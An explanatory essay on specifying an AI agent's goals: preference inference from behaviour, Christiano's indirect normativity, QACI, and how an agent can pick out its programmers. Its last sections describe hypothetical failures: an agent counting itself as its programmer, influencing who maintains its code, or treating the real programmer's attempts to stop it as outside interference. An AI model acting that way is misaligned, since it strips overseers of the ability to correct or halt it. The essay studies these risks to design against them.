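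One reader suspected that people's higher-order standards leave many moral questions open, and that competition for status settles their actual views. Some people may even want to keep further reflection from changing their views. Ku replied that the program ignores such influences and follows only correct reasoning from a person's deepest standards. This reply helps if those standards have definite implications. If they don't, the program will still return an answer, which will depend a good deal on how the programmer defined the weights.

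### Rocks that compute

Ku's matching condition needs protection against an argument Putnam made in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, which is an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. For example, a traffic light goes from green to amber to red and back to green. Over four minutes, a rock also passes through four slightly different physical states, because its temperature changes and its atoms move. If we count the first state as green, the second as amber, the third as red and the fourth as green again, the rock implements the same automaton as the traffic light. The same method could interpret the rock's states over an afternoon as the thoughts of someone choosing a diamond.

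David Chalmers answered in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an interpretation has to be right about what would have happened as well as what did. For a rock to implement a traffic light that turns red when a pedestrian presses a button, something must be able to happen to the rock that counts as pressing the button, and the rock would then have to enter a state that counts as red. Chalmers found that a rock fitted with a clock and a dial could satisfy this condition for many simple machines, so he also required the parts of the machine's state to correspond to separate parts of the object. A brain that stores a belief and a desire in separate places can meet this requirement, but a rock cannot, because its interpretation assigns meanings only to its state as a whole.

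Ku drew on Chalmers's work, and the program covers how a brain would respond to every possible input. Requiring compression also helps rule out interpretations that attribute thoughts to a rock. Such an interpretation needs a separate entry for each moment, so it is at least as long as the list of thoughts.

### Mistakes or preferences?

A woman pays $10,000 for a moissanite ring that the seller calls diamond. Most people would say that she wanted a diamond and made a mistake. But other accounts predict exactly the same purchase:

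| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A diamond | Sensibly, but she cannot tell moissanite from diamond |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To do the opposite of everything she does | She always picks the worst option |
| Nothing | By reflex |

If she returns the ring when she learns the truth, she presumably never wanted moissanite. But this extra evidence doesn't rule out the last three accounts, which also predict the return because it is one more thing she does.

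Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that choosing the simplest account will not solve this. Let $\pi$ be the woman's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. Let $R$ be her preferences and $p$ her planner, meaning her method of turning preferences into behaviour. An account of her is a pair $(p, R)$ such that $p(R)=\pi$.

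Now define preferences $R_\pi$ that give 1 point for doing what $\pi$ says and 0 for anything else, and let $p^*$ be a planner that always takes the action with the most points. This pair yields $\pi$. Anyone who can write down the policy can write down this pair by adding a short, fixed piece of program. If $K$ stands for the length of the shortest description,

$$K(p^*,R_\pi)\le K(\pi)+c$$

where $c$ is a constant. But any other account $(p,R)$ also yields the policy if we run it, so

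$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c'$$

No account of the woman can therefore be much simpler than the one in which she wants to do exactly what she does. The accounts in the last two rows of the table are about as simple as that one. The true account is probably longer, because it also specifies which of her actions were mistakes. Suppose her policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, the account in which she never errs adds 50, and the true account adds 500. If each extra bit halves an account's probability, simplicity favours the false account by a factor of $2^{450}$.

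Reversing any account also produces another of about the same length. If $p$ with $R$ yields the policy, then a planner that flips the sign of the preferences it receives and then acts as $p$ does yields the same policy from $-R$. An observer who relies on simplicity therefore cannot tell what the woman loves from what she hates. As in Smith's problem, the evidence does not rule out the permutation.

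Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs assumptions about people that no amount of behaviour can supply, for example that people who express regret have usually made a mistake. Ku's charity is an assumption of this kind. It excludes the account on which the woman always picks the worst option, but it favours the one on which she never errs, which makes her perfectly rational and is almost as short as possible. Ku's program also has to match the inside of the brain, whereas the theorem concerns only behaviour. If one part of the woman's brain tracks whether the stone is diamond and another tracks how much she wants it, an account that separates beliefs from desires will fit these parts better. This is a good reason to expect some improvement, but nobody has shown that it is enough, and the program still has to identify which of those parts contains the desires.

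### Finding one person

An agent that only needs to ask people what they want doesn't need a theory of their values, but it has to know whom to ask. Arbital suggested looking for the agents that caused the agent's code. In terms of Pearl's causal models, a person caused the code if it would have been different had that person wanted something different, and several candidates meet this condition.

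| Candidate | Wanting something else would have changed the code | Existed before the agent first ran | Knows what the goal was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer who wrote the goal | yes | yes | yes |
| The manager who ordered it | yes | yes | yes |
| Someone who wrote an old software library it uses | yes | yes | no |
| The agent, if it has edited its own code | yes | no | perhaps |

If the definition of the programmers doesn't specify dates, the agent could count itself among them and ask itself for permission. Adding dates prevents this, but also stops the agent from accepting the programmers' successors. If the programmers instead define themselves as whoever currently maintains the code, successors count, but the agent gains a reason to influence who gets the job. This is again a choice between defining people by their role and fixing the realizer. A natural compromise is to fix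 the original programmers as the realizer and let them name their successors, as long as the agent can tell a free choice from one it arranged.

Two proposals try to pick out a person without describing people at all. In Arbital's comments, Christiano called such approaches indirect specifications. His own version, published in 2012 as a formalization of indirect normativity, starts with a detailed record of someone's brain. Let $x_1,\dots,x_m$ be the recorded inputs and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ the recorded responses. In a simplified form, the definition of the person is the shortest program that reproduces the record:

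$$H=\arg\min_q\{\ell(q): q(x_i)=y_i\ \text{for every } i\}$$

Here $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$. The definition then places $H$ in an imaginary environment with enormous computing power and as much time as it needs to think, and the agent's utility function is whatever $H$ eventually writes down. The agent only has to reason about what this process would produce, without running it, as a mathematician can reason about a number without computing all its digits.

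The definition does not mention neurons or atoms, so it still applies under a new physics. However, it works only if the shortest program that fits the record also behaves like the person in situations outside the record, which depends on how much the record contains. If the shortest faithful model of the brain takes $10^{14}$ bits and the record holds only $10^{12}$, a program that lists the recorded responses is a hundred times shorter than the model, and we cannot predict how it would answer a new question. Even with a longer record, the shortest program might model the scanner's faults along with the brain, or reproduce the record by simulating a universe, which has dangers that Christiano later described.

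Ku also objected that $H$ contains all of the person's biases as well as their reasoning. After a thousand years in a strange environment, the simulated person might be wiser or might have slowly gone mad. The reader who asked for the comparison preferred Christiano's design because it takes fewer positions in moral philosophy. Both have a point, since Ku's program can filter out biases only by first deciding what counts as a bias.

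### Locating a file instead of a person

Tamsin Leake's QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) also avoids modelling the brain. A person sits at a computer and opens a file that contains a long, distinctive string of data. The person then writes an answer in a second file, for example over the next day. The agent's goal depends on what the second file would have contained if the first had held a different question.

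In simplified form, let $w$ be the state of the world, according to some hypothesis, when the person opens the first file, and let $b$ be the data in it. The agent looks for a function $\gamma$ that rebuilds the world around any given data, with

$$\gamma(b)=w$$

To ask a new question $b'$, it computes $w'=\gamma(b')$, a world that differs only in the contents of the file. It then works out how $w'$ would develop over the day and reads the answer. The simulated person can think for much longer than a day by feeding each answer into another question, and can finally write down a utility function. Hypotheses and functions with shorter descriptions get more weight.

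The role here is a piece of data's place in the world, and any physics that allows computers will have something to fill it. A long enough string will not occur twice by chance. A random string of 1,000 bits has a probability of $2^{-1000}$ of matching any given stretch of data, so the chance of an accidental match among even $10^{80}$ stretches is below 1 in $10^{220}$.

Deliberate copies are a greater danger. The same data may be on the computer's disk, in its memory and on a backup drive. If $\gamma$ replaces only the backup copy, the person reads and answers the old question, but the agent treats the result as an answer to the new one. A contrived $\gamma$ could also interpret a rock as containing the data, by Putnam's method, or change the person's mood along with the file. The preference for short descriptions should exclude most such functions, but nobody can compute the definition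 exactly, so the programmers can't test it to see which ones remain.

### When the agent asks the wrong person

Asking the programmers was supposed to correct the agent's other mistakes. In the earlier choice between 100 tonnes of diamond and 120 tonnes of lonsdaleite, it expected 60 tonnes if it guessed and 110 if it asked. If it consults a stranger who answers at random and takes the answer as final, it expects

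$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times100+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times120=55$$

tonnes of what the programmers wanted, slightly less than if it had not asked. If it consults a thief who tells it to make glass, it expects none.

Identifying the wrong person also affects every later question. Suppose the agent has 100 doubts about its goal. If each answer independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about one will be wrong, and a programmer who notices the result can correct it. If there is instead a 1 per cent chance that the agent has identified the wrong person, the expected number of mistakes could be the same, but they would all occur together. The real programmer could not correct them, because the agent would not count anything she said as an answer. It might treat her attempts to stop it as interference by an outsider.

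This makes it more important to define the programmers well than to define diamond well. An agent that defines its programmers well can correct a poor definition of diamond by learning what they meant, but one that defines only diamond well has to get everything else right from the start. The programmers could use several unrelated descriptions of themselves, such as the cause of the code, the user of a certain keyboard and the author of a certain file, and have the agent act on an answer only if all the descriptions pick out the same person. If three descriptions each have an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, all three fail in about one in 8,000 cases. At least one fails about 14 per cent of the time, and the agent must then stop and wait, even if the right person is at the keyboard.
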